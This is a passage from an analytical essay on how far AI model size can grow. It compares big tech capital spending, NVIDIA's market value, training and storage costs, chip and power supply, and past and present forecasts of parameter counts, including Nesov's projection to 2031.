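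The evidence on OpenAI and Anthropic is thinner. Xataka's *OpenAI ya supone el 11% de los ingresos de Microsoft* reports that Microsoft received $10 billion in the quarter from its commercial agreements with OpenAI and owns a stake worth about $135 billion. The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* attributes the whole $10 billion to Microsoft's reported 20 percent share of OpenAI's revenue. That would put OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion for the quarter, more than the $46 billion at Amazon's cloud division. Xataka's description, which allows for other payments, is more plausible. For Anthropic, Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026) cites an April report that the company was considering raising money at a valuation of more than $900 billion. Such a valuation is based on what a few investors pay for a small part of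 a company, so it is a poor guide to how much the company can spend.

### Market value as a ceiling on model size

One argument for a limit on scaling is that nobody can build a model whose hardware costs more than a large company such as NVIDIA is worth.

Market value is too high a ceiling to constrain parameter storage. NVIDIA was worth $3.64 trillion on 3 December, according to finanzen.at's *Think Apple Had No Business Surpassing Nvidia in Market Cap?* (2026). That much money would buy enough racks and buildings to store about 10 quintillion parameters, ten thousand times as many as a brain-sized model has.

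The argument is stronger when it concerns training and rests on investors' trust instead of a share price. A company can spend only what it earns, borrows and raises from shareholders. All of these depend on people believing that the spending will pay off, so no firm can spend more than investors will entrust to it.

Oracle may already be close to that point. S&P Global cut Oracle's credit rating to one notch above junk, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026). In October, the company said its capital spending would peak this fiscal year and next, and promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through fiscal 2030.

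Investors have also punished much stronger companies. Alphabet's shares fell 12.64 percent on the day after it reported its negative cash flow, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Fall 12.64% as Quarterly Spending Tops Cash Flow* (2026). Estimates of that day's loss in market value ranged from $480 billion to $511 billion, more than twice the company's capital expenditure for the year. Slower growth in search advertising contributed to the fall. Alphabet nevertheless kept its plan for 2026, and Gerut reports that it expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027. Amazon's shares fell too, but its chief executive said the company would spend "meaningfully more" next year, according to CNA's *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026). So far, investors' disapproval has not stopped the largest companies from spending.

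The trust version of the argument is sound, but market value is a bad measure of that trust because it isn't cash a company can spend. NVIDIA lost $1.9 trillion of market value between 1 October and 3 December while its sales kept growing. On one day during that period, it gained about $1 trillion because its board brought back Jensen Huang as chief executive, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Is Now Second To Apple In The World's Most Valued Companies*. Neither change affected how much cash NVIDIA had to spend on hardware. In April, Amazon was worth $2.8 trillion but had produced only $1.2 billion of free cash flow in a year.

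To turn market value into money, a company has to sell new shares, and a very large sale would push down their price. Alphabet raised $84.8 billion this way in June, about 2.4 percent of its value in late October. Capital expenditure is a better guide than market value to what a company can afford in a year. Alphabet's planned capital expenditure for 2026 is about 6 percent of its market value, and Amazon's is about 8 percent.

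Market value also changes with the success of the technology. NVIDIA was worth $1.91 trillion in February 2024 (Tully, *Nvidia investors are on top of the world*, 2024) and close to $6 trillion in early October 2026 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value*, 2026). A 2024 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares AI investment to an epidemic. Spending keeps growing if each generation of models attracts enough money, or lowers costs enough, to make the next one possible, and otherwise it dies out. By the post's guess, a $75 billion model would take a significant fraction of Microsoft's or Google's resources, maybe half. Alphabet now spends that much in less than five months, so a ceiling based on its 2024 finances would already be out of date.

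The comparison also assigns the full cost of the hardware to one model. If the machines last four years, a 100-day training run uses only 7 percent of their life, and the owner can then train other models on them or serve customers. Governments could also buy the hardware. The US federal government spends about $7 trillion a year, nearly twice NVIDIA's market value, although most of that money is committed to pensions, health care, defence and interest.

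### Estimating AI revenue from NVIDIA's market value

Market value can also serve as evidence of how much money people expect AI to make. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Todd (2024), in *The market plausibly expects AI software to create trillions of dollars*, worked backwards from NVIDIA's market value:

1. At NVIDIA's profit margins, its value implied that the market for AI chips would grow to more than $180 billion a year, or around $200 billion by 2027.
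2. Other hardware and electricity add about 80 percent to the cost of the chips, which brings the total to $360 billion.
3. Companies that sell AI software have labour costs of at least another 40 percent, so they need about $500 billion of revenue a year to avoid losses, or $800 billion to earn normal profits.

Todd concluded that if these expectations were right, AI would earn enough by 2027 to make training runs of $10 billion or more easy to fund.

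Several readers objected. Wayne Chang pointed out that a share price reflects the total value of future profits but can't show when they will arrive, so the same price fits fast growth until 2027 or slower growth until 2035. Grayden argued that the price was consistent with Todd's numbers but did not imply them, because estimating revenue from profit requires a guess about margins. Todd replied that NVIDIA's margins were already very high, so they were more likely to fall than rise, and the chip market would then have to be even larger to justify the share price.

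Another commenter, flyingkiwiguy, gave a different reason why NVIDIA's market value might be a misleading guide to AI investment. The commenter thought that serving models would probably cost far more than training them and that NVIDIA had a weaker position in serving, so investment could grow enormously without NVIDIA receiving most of it.

Sales have since grown faster than Todd estimated. NVIDIA's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in its latest quarter, a rate of about $430 billion a year, which is more than twice his figure for 2027. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of producing what it sells, is still 74.8 percent. Chang was right that one could not tell the timing of growth from the share price, since the growth came early. Flyingkiwiguy's point also has some support, because Google now sells its TPUs to other companies and Amazon installs its own chips.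 NVIDIA's value does not reflect spending on those chips, so it is better evidence of the whole market's minimum size than of its actual size.

Todd's multipliers suggest that today's chip spending of $430 billion a year would require about $1.1 trillion of AI revenue to avoid losses. The cloud divisions of Amazon, Google and Microsoft together take in about $440 billion a year, and much of that has nothing to do with AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because new chips will earn money for several years and NVIDIA's revenue already includes some of the other hardware. Still, today's budgets would be hard to sustain without a lot of growth that has not happened yet.

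### Why training costs overtake storage costs

At six operations per parameter per token and the Chinchilla rule's 20 tokens per parameter, training a dense model with N parameters takes

6 × N × 20N = 120 × N² operations

Ten times as many parameters need ten times the memory but a hundred times the computation.

To convert operations into dollars, suppose a company trains on Vera Rubin racks in 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of their peak speed. Each rack then performs about 5 × 10^17 operations per second. A rack and its share of the building cost $10.8 million, and four years of electricity and upkeep bring the total to roughly $12 million. The last column of the table gives the cost of only the part of those four years that the run uses. The storage column assumes 4.5 bits per parameter and counts only the part of a rack that the weights occupy.

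| Dense model | Operations to train | Storage for the weights | Hardware for a 100-day run | Cost of the run itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | $0.37 million | $0.3 billion | $23 million |
| 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^28 | $3.7 million | $30 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 100 trillion | 1.2 × 10^30 | $37 million | $3 trillion | $230 billion |
| 1,000 trillion | 1.2 × 10^32 | $367 million | $300 trillion | $23 trillion |

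The training run costs about 60 times as much as the storage at one trillion parameters and about 60,000 times as much at a quadrillion. Buying the hardware for the largest run would take more than twice the world's annual economic output. These amounts leave out the network between racks, failed runs and earlier experiments, so the actual gap is wider. Serving many users takes far more racks than storing one copy, which narrows the gap, but a company can buy those racks gradually as paying customers arrive.

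A sparse model changes the result considerably. With 100 trillion parameters in total and a sparsity of 30x, 3.3 trillion are active. At Nesov's ratio of 240 tokens per active parameter, training takes 1.6 × 10^28 operations, 75 times fewer than for the dense model:

| 100 trillion parameters | Operations to train | Storage for the weights | Hardware for a 100-day run | Cost of the run itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
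| Dense | 1.2 × 10^30 | $37 million | $3 trillion | $230 billion |
| Sparse, 30x | 1.6 × 10^28 | $37 million | $40 billion | $3 billion |

The sparse run would cost a fifth of Alphabet's capital expenditure for 2026, but part of the saving comes from training a weaker model. If a sparsity of 30x improves a model as much as six times the computation, as Nesov assumes, the sparse model would match a dense one with about 28 trillion parameters, and the saving at equal quality would be sixfold. Training the sparse model would take 800 trillion tokens, or 24 passes through a dataset the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, the performance of sparse models began to decline after four passes. A shortage of text could therefore prevent this model from being trained, even though a single company could pay for it.

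The same prices give the largest model that a budget could train if all of it went to the hardware for one 100-day run:

| Budget | Largest dense model | Largest sparse model, 30x |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2026, $200 billion | 26 trillion | 220 trillion |
| Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies in 2027, $1,163 billion | 63 trillion | 540 trillion |
| NVIDIA's market value, $3.64 trillion | 111 trillion | 960 trillion |

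Since computation grows with the square of model size, even a large error in the budget changes the size of the largest affordable model only modestly. A budget equal to NVIDIA's market value would be 18 times Alphabet's capital expenditure but would buy a model only 4.3 times as large. A tenfold fall in the price of computation would make the largest affordable model only about three times bigger. A company that trained for a year instead of 100 days could train a model almost twice as large on the same machines.

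No company would put its whole budget into one training run, and current runs use far less than that. Nesov guesses that the largest runs of 2026 will use 1.3 × 10^27 operations, and a run of that size would need about $3 billion of Vera Rubin racks. The rest of the money pays for serving customers, research, and computers that cloud companies rent to others.

A model also has to earn back its cost, which again depends more on computation than on storage. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter. At the prices above, a million tokens would cost about $38 with a dense model of 100 trillion parameters, $380 with a dense model of a quadrillion, and $13 with a quadrillion-parameter model that has a sparsity of 30x. These figures are for reading text, which keeps the chips busy. Generating text usually costs more. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens for Kimi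 K3.1 Pro. Customers might perhaps pay somewhat more than that for the sparse model, but the dense quadrillion-parameter model would have to be worth dozens of times as much per token to them.

### Whether chips or money run out first

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is a tiny part of what factories produce. D'Innocenzio reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds. At that rate, if each chip had the 144 GB of a Trainium3, Amazon would add enough usable memory to hold a quadrillion 4.5-bit parameters every 19 hours.

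Chips for training are harder to get. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin platform generated $20 billion in sales in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At $7.8 million each, that is about 2,600 racks. The 100-day training run for a dense model with 10 trillion parameters would need 2,760, slightly more than the entire quarter's output.

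Output should grow quickly. NVIDIA has committed to buy $203 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity for its fiscal year 2028, which begins in early 2027. It expects gross margins of 71 to 72 percent next quarter. If those margins hold, the supplies would support roughly $700 billion of sales, or 90,000 Vera Rubin racks. Cantor's contacts mentioned about 15 million GPUs, enough to fill 208,000 racks, but it is unclear what period they meant. Neither estimate includes chips from Google, Amazon or AMD.

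| Model and 100-day run | Racks needed | Share of 90,000 racks | Share of 208,000 racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 10 trillion | 2,760 | 3% | 1% |
| Sparse 30x, 100 trillion | 3,700 | 4% | 2% |
| Dense, 100 trillion | 276,000 | 307% | 133% |
| Sparse 30x, 1,000 trillion | 367,000 | 408% | 177% |

A rich company could buy enough chips to train the first two models. The last two would need more racks than NVIDIA could supply on either estimate, and at $3 trillion and $4 trillion, they would cost several times what the largest cloud companies may spend in 2027. Supplying the electricity would be just as difficult. At 250 kilowatts per rack, 276,000 racks would draw 69 gigawatts, about three times the capacity of the Three Gorges Dam in China, the world's largest power plant.

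For models between these extremes, whether money or computing capacity is the first limit depends on the company. Microsoft ran short of capacity first. It forecast $50 billion of capital expenditure for the quarter but spent $45.2 billion, because computing capacity it had ordered from other firms arrived late. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* (2026) reports that Microsoft lowered its plan for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion for this reason, and mentions electricity shortages and local opposition as obstacles for the industry. Oracle, with its weak credit rating, is more likely to reach its financial limit first.

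For the industry as a whole, the two limits are hard to separate. When factories can't produce more, bigger budgets raise prices instead of adding chips. Meta raised its 2026 spending plan in April partly because components had become more expensive, according to Business Standard, so some of the increase bought no additional computing power. Over several years, though, spending determines supply. NVIDIA's supply commitments grew from $119 billion to $390 billion within six months, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multi-year memory contracts. Such contracts allow memory makers to build factories, but NVIDIA can only afford to sign them if its customers keep buying.

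## Forecasts of model size, past and present

Forecasters who reasoned from what companies could afford have often expected much larger models than developers later built. Forecasting model size requires estimating hardware costs, how much companies will spend on hardware, and how developers will divide computation between more parameters and more training text. The early forecasts were wrong mainly about spending and model design.

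### Models a hundred times larger than GPT-3

In mid-2020, soon after OpenAI presented GPT-3, Andy Jones argued that much larger projects were already affordable. GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computing time and perhaps another $10 million in salaries. Jones roughly estimated that Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Any of them could have spent a billion dollars on a project 100 times larger, and Jones expected such projects within months.

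Nine months after the forecast, nobody had announced a model of the predicted scale, and Jones called the post "shrill". OpenAI came close to that scale with GPT-4, which took about 67 times as much computation as GPT-3. But it trained GPT-4 in 2022 and released it in March 2023, more than two and a half years after the forecast.

Jones was, if anything, too cautious about cost. *The AI Brick Wall* (Patel, 2023) gives $1.50 an hour as the usual price of an A100 in a large cluster. OpenAI is rumoured to have used roughly 24,000 A100s for three months for GPT-4, which would cost about $80 million at that price.

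The bigger mistake was to overestimate how much laboratories were willing to spend. The writer Gwern Branwen explained at the time that Google's two AI laboratories did not believe scale alone would bring large gains. Google Brain wanted results it could soon use in products, and DeepMind expected to build AI piece by piece, using the brain as a guide. By 2022 both had moved a long way towards scaling. Chip supply was also an obstacle. GPT-3's chips were worth about 1 percent of NVIDIA's quarterly data-centre sales, so a few projects 100 times larger would have needed several quarters' output. Jones noted this but still expected the projects within months.

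The forecast is less accurate if "100 times" refers to parameters. By outside estimates, GPT-4 has only 2 to 10 times as many parameters as GPT-3, because OpenAI also used the extra computation to train on more text. A model with 100 times GPT-3's parameters would have 17.5 trillion, more than Nesov's estimate of 10 trillion for the largest models of 2026.

### A hundred trillion parameters by 2023

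In April 2021, Huang (2021), NVIDIA's chief executive, told the company's developer conference that he expected models with several trillion parameters within a year and more than 100 trillion by 2023. His slide plotted seven language models, from ELMo with 94 million parameters in 2018 to GPT-3 with 175 billion in 2020. Over that period, model size had doubled about every two and a half months. Nine more doublings at that rate would have brought it close to 100 trillion parameters in less than two years.

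Other figures in the same speech make the forecast look implausible. Huang said that a trillion-parameter model would take three to four months to train on NVIDIA's Selene supercomputer, which consisted of four units called SuperPODs. A full SuperPOD cost $60 million. Training a model 100 times larger on the same amount of text in the same time would therefore have taken 100 Selenes, or about $24 billion of hardware, more than Google or Microsoft spent on capital expenditure in 2020. If the text had grown in proportion to the parameters, in line with the Chinchilla rule published a year later, the hardware would have cost $2.4 trillion.

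Later in 2021, people discussing very large models online recalled NVIDIA's forecast. One participant suspected that it was marketing or that it included mixtures of experts. Branwen was sure it included them. By then, developers had announced mixtures of experts with more than a trillion parameters, and Facebook had a recommendation system with 12 trillion, most of them in lookup tables. Branwen thought a 100-trillion-parameter model of that kind was plausible but would mean little for AI's abilities. Huang never said that the models would be dense, but all seven models on his slide were, so he was at least extrapolating from dense models.

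Branwen also argued that people should measure models by computation instead of parameters. Microsoft's ZeRO software could fit 100 trillion parameters into a cluster, but training them might take "the next decade or two". He was right about NVIDIA's forecast, which treated model size as a separate trend and ignored the computation needed for training. But counting only computation goes too far as general advice, because a finished model also has to fit into the machines that serve it.

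Developers then had a commercial reason to stop making models larger. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* attributes the move to smaller models to the surge in demand after ChatGPT and GPT-4. Until early 2023, developers chose the size that gave the best model for a given amount of training computation, and that size grew as they used more computation. Once serving users accounts for much of the cost, it is cheaper overall to train a smaller model on more text. Meta, for example, used much more computation for Llama 3 70B than for Llama 2 70B but kept the size the same.

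### Limits that moved

In January 2023, Patel, who runs the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, put the practical limit for dense models on the hardware of the time between 1 and 10 trillion parameters. He estimated that training a 1-trillion-parameter model would cost about $300 million and that 100,000 A100s could do it in three months. Training a 10-trillion-parameter model would cost about $30 billion and take a million A100s over two years. Finishing it in three months would require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of servers.

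These costs were about right for A100s. On Vera Rubin racks at 2026 prices, the 10-trillion-parameter run would cost about $2.3 billion, a thirteenth of Patel's figure. The hardware to finish it in 100 days would cost $30 billion. The real drop is somewhat smaller, because Patel's figure includes a cloud company's profit and the newer one leaves out the network between racks. Most of the drop comes from switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which is 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Without the switch, costs would have fallen only threefold in almost four years.

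Patel expected the limit to move because new hardware was coming and developers would change their designs. The article's subtitle said that GPT-4 would "break past" the limit for dense models. If GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, as rumoured, that prediction was correct.

In late 2021, a writer called Veedrac argued on physical and financial grounds that models could keep growing. Veedrac imagined a company spending $10 billion on one model. If a fifth of that went to finished silicon wafers at $20,000 each, the company would get 100,000 wafers, about half a month's output from one advanced factory. Cerebras, which makes wafer-sized processors, was then talking about training a sparse 100-trillion-parameter model in a year on 1,000 of its machines. The imagined company could afford 100 times as many.

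Veedrac saw memory as the weak point. The price and capacity of ordinary memory chips had barely improved since about 2010, because each bit needs a tiny capacitor that manufacturers can hardly shrink further. But many laboratories were working on alternatives, such as switches made of carbon nanotubes, and Veedrac thought it almost inevitable that one of them would replace today's memory.

Four years later, Veedrac reviewed these claims. The claim about money had held up. A training system with 100,000 H100s cost $4 billion to $5 billion in 2024, and the one OpenAI planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas, was to cost more than $20 billion. The claim about new kinds of memory had not held up, since little more had been heard of most candidates, and Intel and Micron's 3D XPoint had reached the market but been discontinued. Veedrac concluded that having ten possible solutions to a problem is less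 useful than it seems, because new nanotechnologies rarely succeed. The successful solution was to stack ordinary memory chips. An accelerator's memory grew from 80 GB on the largest A100 in 2021 to 288 GB on Rubin, and its reading speed rose from 2 to 19.2 TB per second.

Veedrac also admitted underestimating a different memory problem. Processors keep the data they are working on in small, very fast memory cells on the chip, and these cells have almost stopped shrinking. The next generation of factories will fit less than 20 percent more cells into the same area.

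### Nesov's projection to 2031

Nesov's 2026 projection estimates training computation, text and serving hardware separately. The table below gives its main results, with parameters in trillions. The last column gives the size of the largest 4-bit model that each year's hardware could serve at 80 tokens per second.

| Model of | Power for training | Operations | Sparsity | Active | Total | Serving limit |
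|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20 MW | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8x | 0.17 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 50 MW | 2 × 10^26 | 8x | 0.53 | 4.2 | 1.1–1.3 |
| 2025 | 150 MW | 6 × 10^26 | 8x | 0.9 | 7.2 | 27 |
| 2026 | 300 MW | 1.3 × 10^27 | 8x | 1.3 | 10 | 20–27 |
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10^27 | 8x | 3.8 | 30 | 83 |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10^28 | 30x | 7.9 | 240 | 442 |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10^28 | 30x | 22 | 650 | 1,700 |
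| 2030 | 7 GW | 10^29 | 30x | 26 | 790 | 2,900 |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10^29 | 30x | 48 | 1,400 | 2,900 |

The sizes in the table are the best choice for the computation and text available, whether or not the hardware could serve them. The 2028 model shows how Nesov arrives at them:

1. **Power.** Nesov expects a leading AI company to have 10 gigawatts of computers of its own by the end of 2027 and to use 3 of them for one training run. A gigawatt supplies about 800,000 Blackwell processor dies, two to each GPU, so the run has 2.4 million.
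2. **Computation.** Each die performs 2.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. At 40 percent of that speed for three months, they perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in total.
3. **Sparsity.** At a sparsity of 30x, the best ratio is 240 tokens per active parameter. Training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so the number of active parameters is √(2 × 10^28 ÷ (6 × 240)), or 3.7 trillion. They call for about 900 trillion tokens.
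4. **Text.** Nesov assumes that only 200 trillion different tokens exist, perhaps half of them text. This is 4.5 times too few. Nesov splits the shortfall evenly, making the model √4.5 = 2.1 times larger and training it on 2.1 passes through the data. That gives 7.9 trillion active parameters.
5. **Total.** Thirty times 7.9 trillion is about 240 trillion.

The fourth step explains why the projected models grow so fast. With unlimited text, the parameter count rises with the square root of the computation. Once text is scarce, the formula becomes

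active parameters = (C ÷ 6)^0.75 ÷ (r^0.25 × U^0.5)

where C is the number of operations, r the best ratio of tokens to active parameters, and U the number of different tokens. Ten times as much computation then gives 5.6 times as many parameters instead of 3.2 times, because the developer has nothing better to do with it. By 2031, the shortage of text makes the model four times larger than it would otherwise be. The evidence for splitting the shortfall evenly is thin, since it comes from a single paper that, by Nesov's own account, only vaguely suggests it.

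### From a memory limit to a computation limit

In this projection, memory limited model size most in 2024, when the best size for the available computation was more than three times what eight-GPU servers could run at a good speed. A company could either release a smaller model or accept a slow and expensive one. Racks of 72 GPUs removed this limit for models with a sparsity of 8x.

Until 2027, memory limits how sparse a model can be. At 30x sparsity, the 2027 model would have 96 trillion parameters, more than the 83 trillion that four Rubin racks can serve. From 2028, Nesov expects Rubin Ultra racks to have more than enough memory for 30x models, so model size will depend on how much computation a company can put into training.

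That turning point depends on Kyber, the large rack for Rubin Ultra, whose reported delay would leave companies short of these racks until about 2029. With only today's Rubin racks, the limit in 2028 stays at 83 trillion parameters, spread over four racks. A company that accepts 40 tokens per second could use nine racks, given Rubin's current reading time of 15 milliseconds, and serve about 186 trillion. Both limits are below the projected 240 trillion, so memory would still limit the size of the models NVIDIA's customers could serve that year. One reader of the projection concluded that OpenAI would fall behind Google and Anthropic, which can use Google's much larger TPU pods. This might well happen if larger models are much better, but a company that cannot serve a 30x model can still train a less sparse one with the same computation.

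### How firm the 2028 figure is

The forecast model size rises from 10 trillion parameters in 2026 to 240 trillion in 2028. Recalculating the 2028 size with one assumption changed at a time shows which assumptions cause the increase.

| Change | Total parameters in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 240 trillion |
| 100 trillion different tokens instead of 200 trillion | 335 trillion |
| 480 tokens per active parameter instead of 240 | 200 trillion |
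| 2 gigawatts for training instead of 3 | 175 trillion |
| Unlimited text | 110 trillion |
| Sparsity of 8x, with 120 tokens per active parameter | 75 trillion |

The choice of sparsity matters most. The projection raises it from 8x to 30x between 2027 and 2028. Without this change, the 2028 model would have 75 trillion parameters, only 2.5 times as many as the year before. Nesov's reason is that inactive parameters need few other resources once there is memory for them, so companies have no strong reason to leave them out. But repeated text harms sparse models more, and Nesov's 2031 model needs 3.9 passes through the data, close to the four at which Jha and colleagues' sparse models began to decline.

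One critic who favoured high sparsity became more open to lower sparsity for the largest models after Nesov pointed out how much text those models need. The critic added that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much data the companies have. Images, video and code collected from users could add a lot to the supply.

The same critic objected to the fixed ratio of tokens to parameters. A newer formula called Farseer implies that the best ratio rises with the amount of computation, and the critic found that the errors of a Chinchilla-style formula on Farseer's data follow a pattern that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Nesov replied that those experiments stop at 3 × 10^21 operations, millions of times fewer than the 2028 run, and preferred to assume a roughly stable ratio. The choice of ratio has a limited effect on the 2028 model because there isn't enough text to follow either rule.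 Doubling the ratio makes the model only about a sixth smaller, as the table shows.

The power figures are also in some doubt. A reader pointed out that Dylan Patel expected Anthropic and OpenAI to have five or six gigawatts each by the end of 2026, while Nesov assumes three or four. Nesov answered that the higher figure includes computers that cloud companies use to serve the models to their own customers, and the AI companies cannot use these computers for training.

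A model with 24 times as many parameters would not be 24 times better. Nesov estimates that the 2028 model will use 15 times as many operations as the 2026 one, and that higher sparsity will make each operation about twice as effective. A shortage of training text cancels part of the gain, leaving the equivalent of perhaps 20 times as much computation. Nesov guesses that the improvement would be about as large as that from Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to Mythos 5. The step from 2028 to 2031 would be smaller.

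The price for users would not rise 24-fold either, because the cost of reading a token depends on active parameters. The 2028 model has six times as many active parameters as the 2026 model, but Nesov expects computation on Rubin to cost 1.8 times less than on the GB200. If the 2026 model is Mythos 5, which costs $10 per million input tokens, its 2028 successor might cost $33 per million for input and $165 for output. Businesses might pay that for difficult work, but it would be far too expensive for most chatbot use.

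### What the training systems would cost

A year before this projection, Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argued that the growth in computation could not last because spending would have to grow too fast. The argument compares the largest training systems two years apart:

| Year | Training system | Operations per second (16-bit) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,000 A100s | 7.2 × 10^18 | |
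| 2024 | 100,000 H100s | 10^20 | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1.1 × 10^21 | $22–28 billion |
| 2028, if the trend continues | | 1.5 × 10^22 | $140 billion |
| 2030, if the trend continues | | | $770 billion |

Computation grew about 3.55-fold per year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of 1.4, and higher spending accounted for the rest. Nesov considered $140 billion "borderline plausible" but thought nobody would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Once spending stops growing, computation would grow only 1.4-fold per year. At these rates, computation would grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

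Several readers thought this too pessimistic. One expected NVIDIA to lose most of its profit margin, which would cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Nesov calculated that even a 60 percent cut would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward by less than three years, because the cut could happen only once. Another reader used chip supply instead of budgets to estimate that computation would grow 1.56-fold per year if, each year, factories produced 30 percent more chips and chips became 20 percent more efficient. Nesov reached a similar rate by allowing spending to rise by 10 percent a year, which moves the date from 2050 to 2045.

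Other replies pointed to a sharper slowdown. If companies stop increasing their spending on chips, chipmakers may also stop increasing theirs on research, and then even the factor of 1.4 could shrink. Nesov accepted this possibility but noted that chip improvements take many years to arrive, so research funded by today's boom could still bring gains in the 2030s. Nesov also thought that 5-gigawatt sites for a single AI company might not appear until 2029 to 2031, because there was not yet enough talk of building them for 2028.

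In the later projection, training computation grows almost fourfold per year from 2026 to 2028, but only about 2.2-fold per year from 2028 to 2031. In the replies to *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov cites a cost of about $50 billion per gigawatt, including buildings. At that rate, the 3 gigawatts for the 2028 model would cost about $150 billion, close to the earlier $140 billion, and the 11 gigawatts for the 2031 model would cost about $550 billion. These are not the costs of single models, because the company would already own most of the machines and use them for other work before and after the training run. At the 2026 price of Vera Rubin racks, the hardware for the 2028 run would cost only about $50 billion, but Nesov assumes that the company trains on older Blackwell chips and keeps the new ones for serving.

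Jones expected companies to increase spending sooner than they did, while Nesov seems to have underestimated how much they would spend. In 2025, Nesov assumed that a large technology company could afford about $80 billion a year in capital expenditure. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027. Either company could now easily afford a $140 billion system in 2028 if, as Nesov assumes, it can put much of two years' spending into one system. A $770 billion system would still take more than two and a half years of Alphabet's spending at the 2027 rate.

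Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* examines the supply of chips and electricity and concludes that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be feasible by 2030 if developers are willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. Nesov projects half that amount for 2030 and slightly more than 2 × 10^29 operations for 2031. The two forecasts are about a year apart, but they do not independently confirm that such runs will happen, because Epoch AI's describes what is possible and Nesov's assumes that spending continues. In its scenarios for the number of large models up to 2030, Epoch AI treats future investment as uncertain and includes a conservative and an aggressive case.

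### Recent forecasts were mostly too low

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too low, unlike the early forecasts of model size, which were too high. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

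Todd predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher did not expect AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

These results are weak evidence about parameter counts. Models improved faster than most people expected but grew much more slowly than Huang predicted. Size is therefore a poor guide to ability, and fast progress does not prove that models are getting larger.

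The revenue forecasts matter more for model size, because Nesov's 2025 argument for a slowdown assumed that AI would not become a huge commercial success. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may instead prove too high.

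If revenue keeps growing this fast, companies will find it easier to pay for the training systems that Nesov projects for 2028 and later. They could still choose smaller models, as they did after GPT-4, and spend the money on reinforcement learning or on serving more users.
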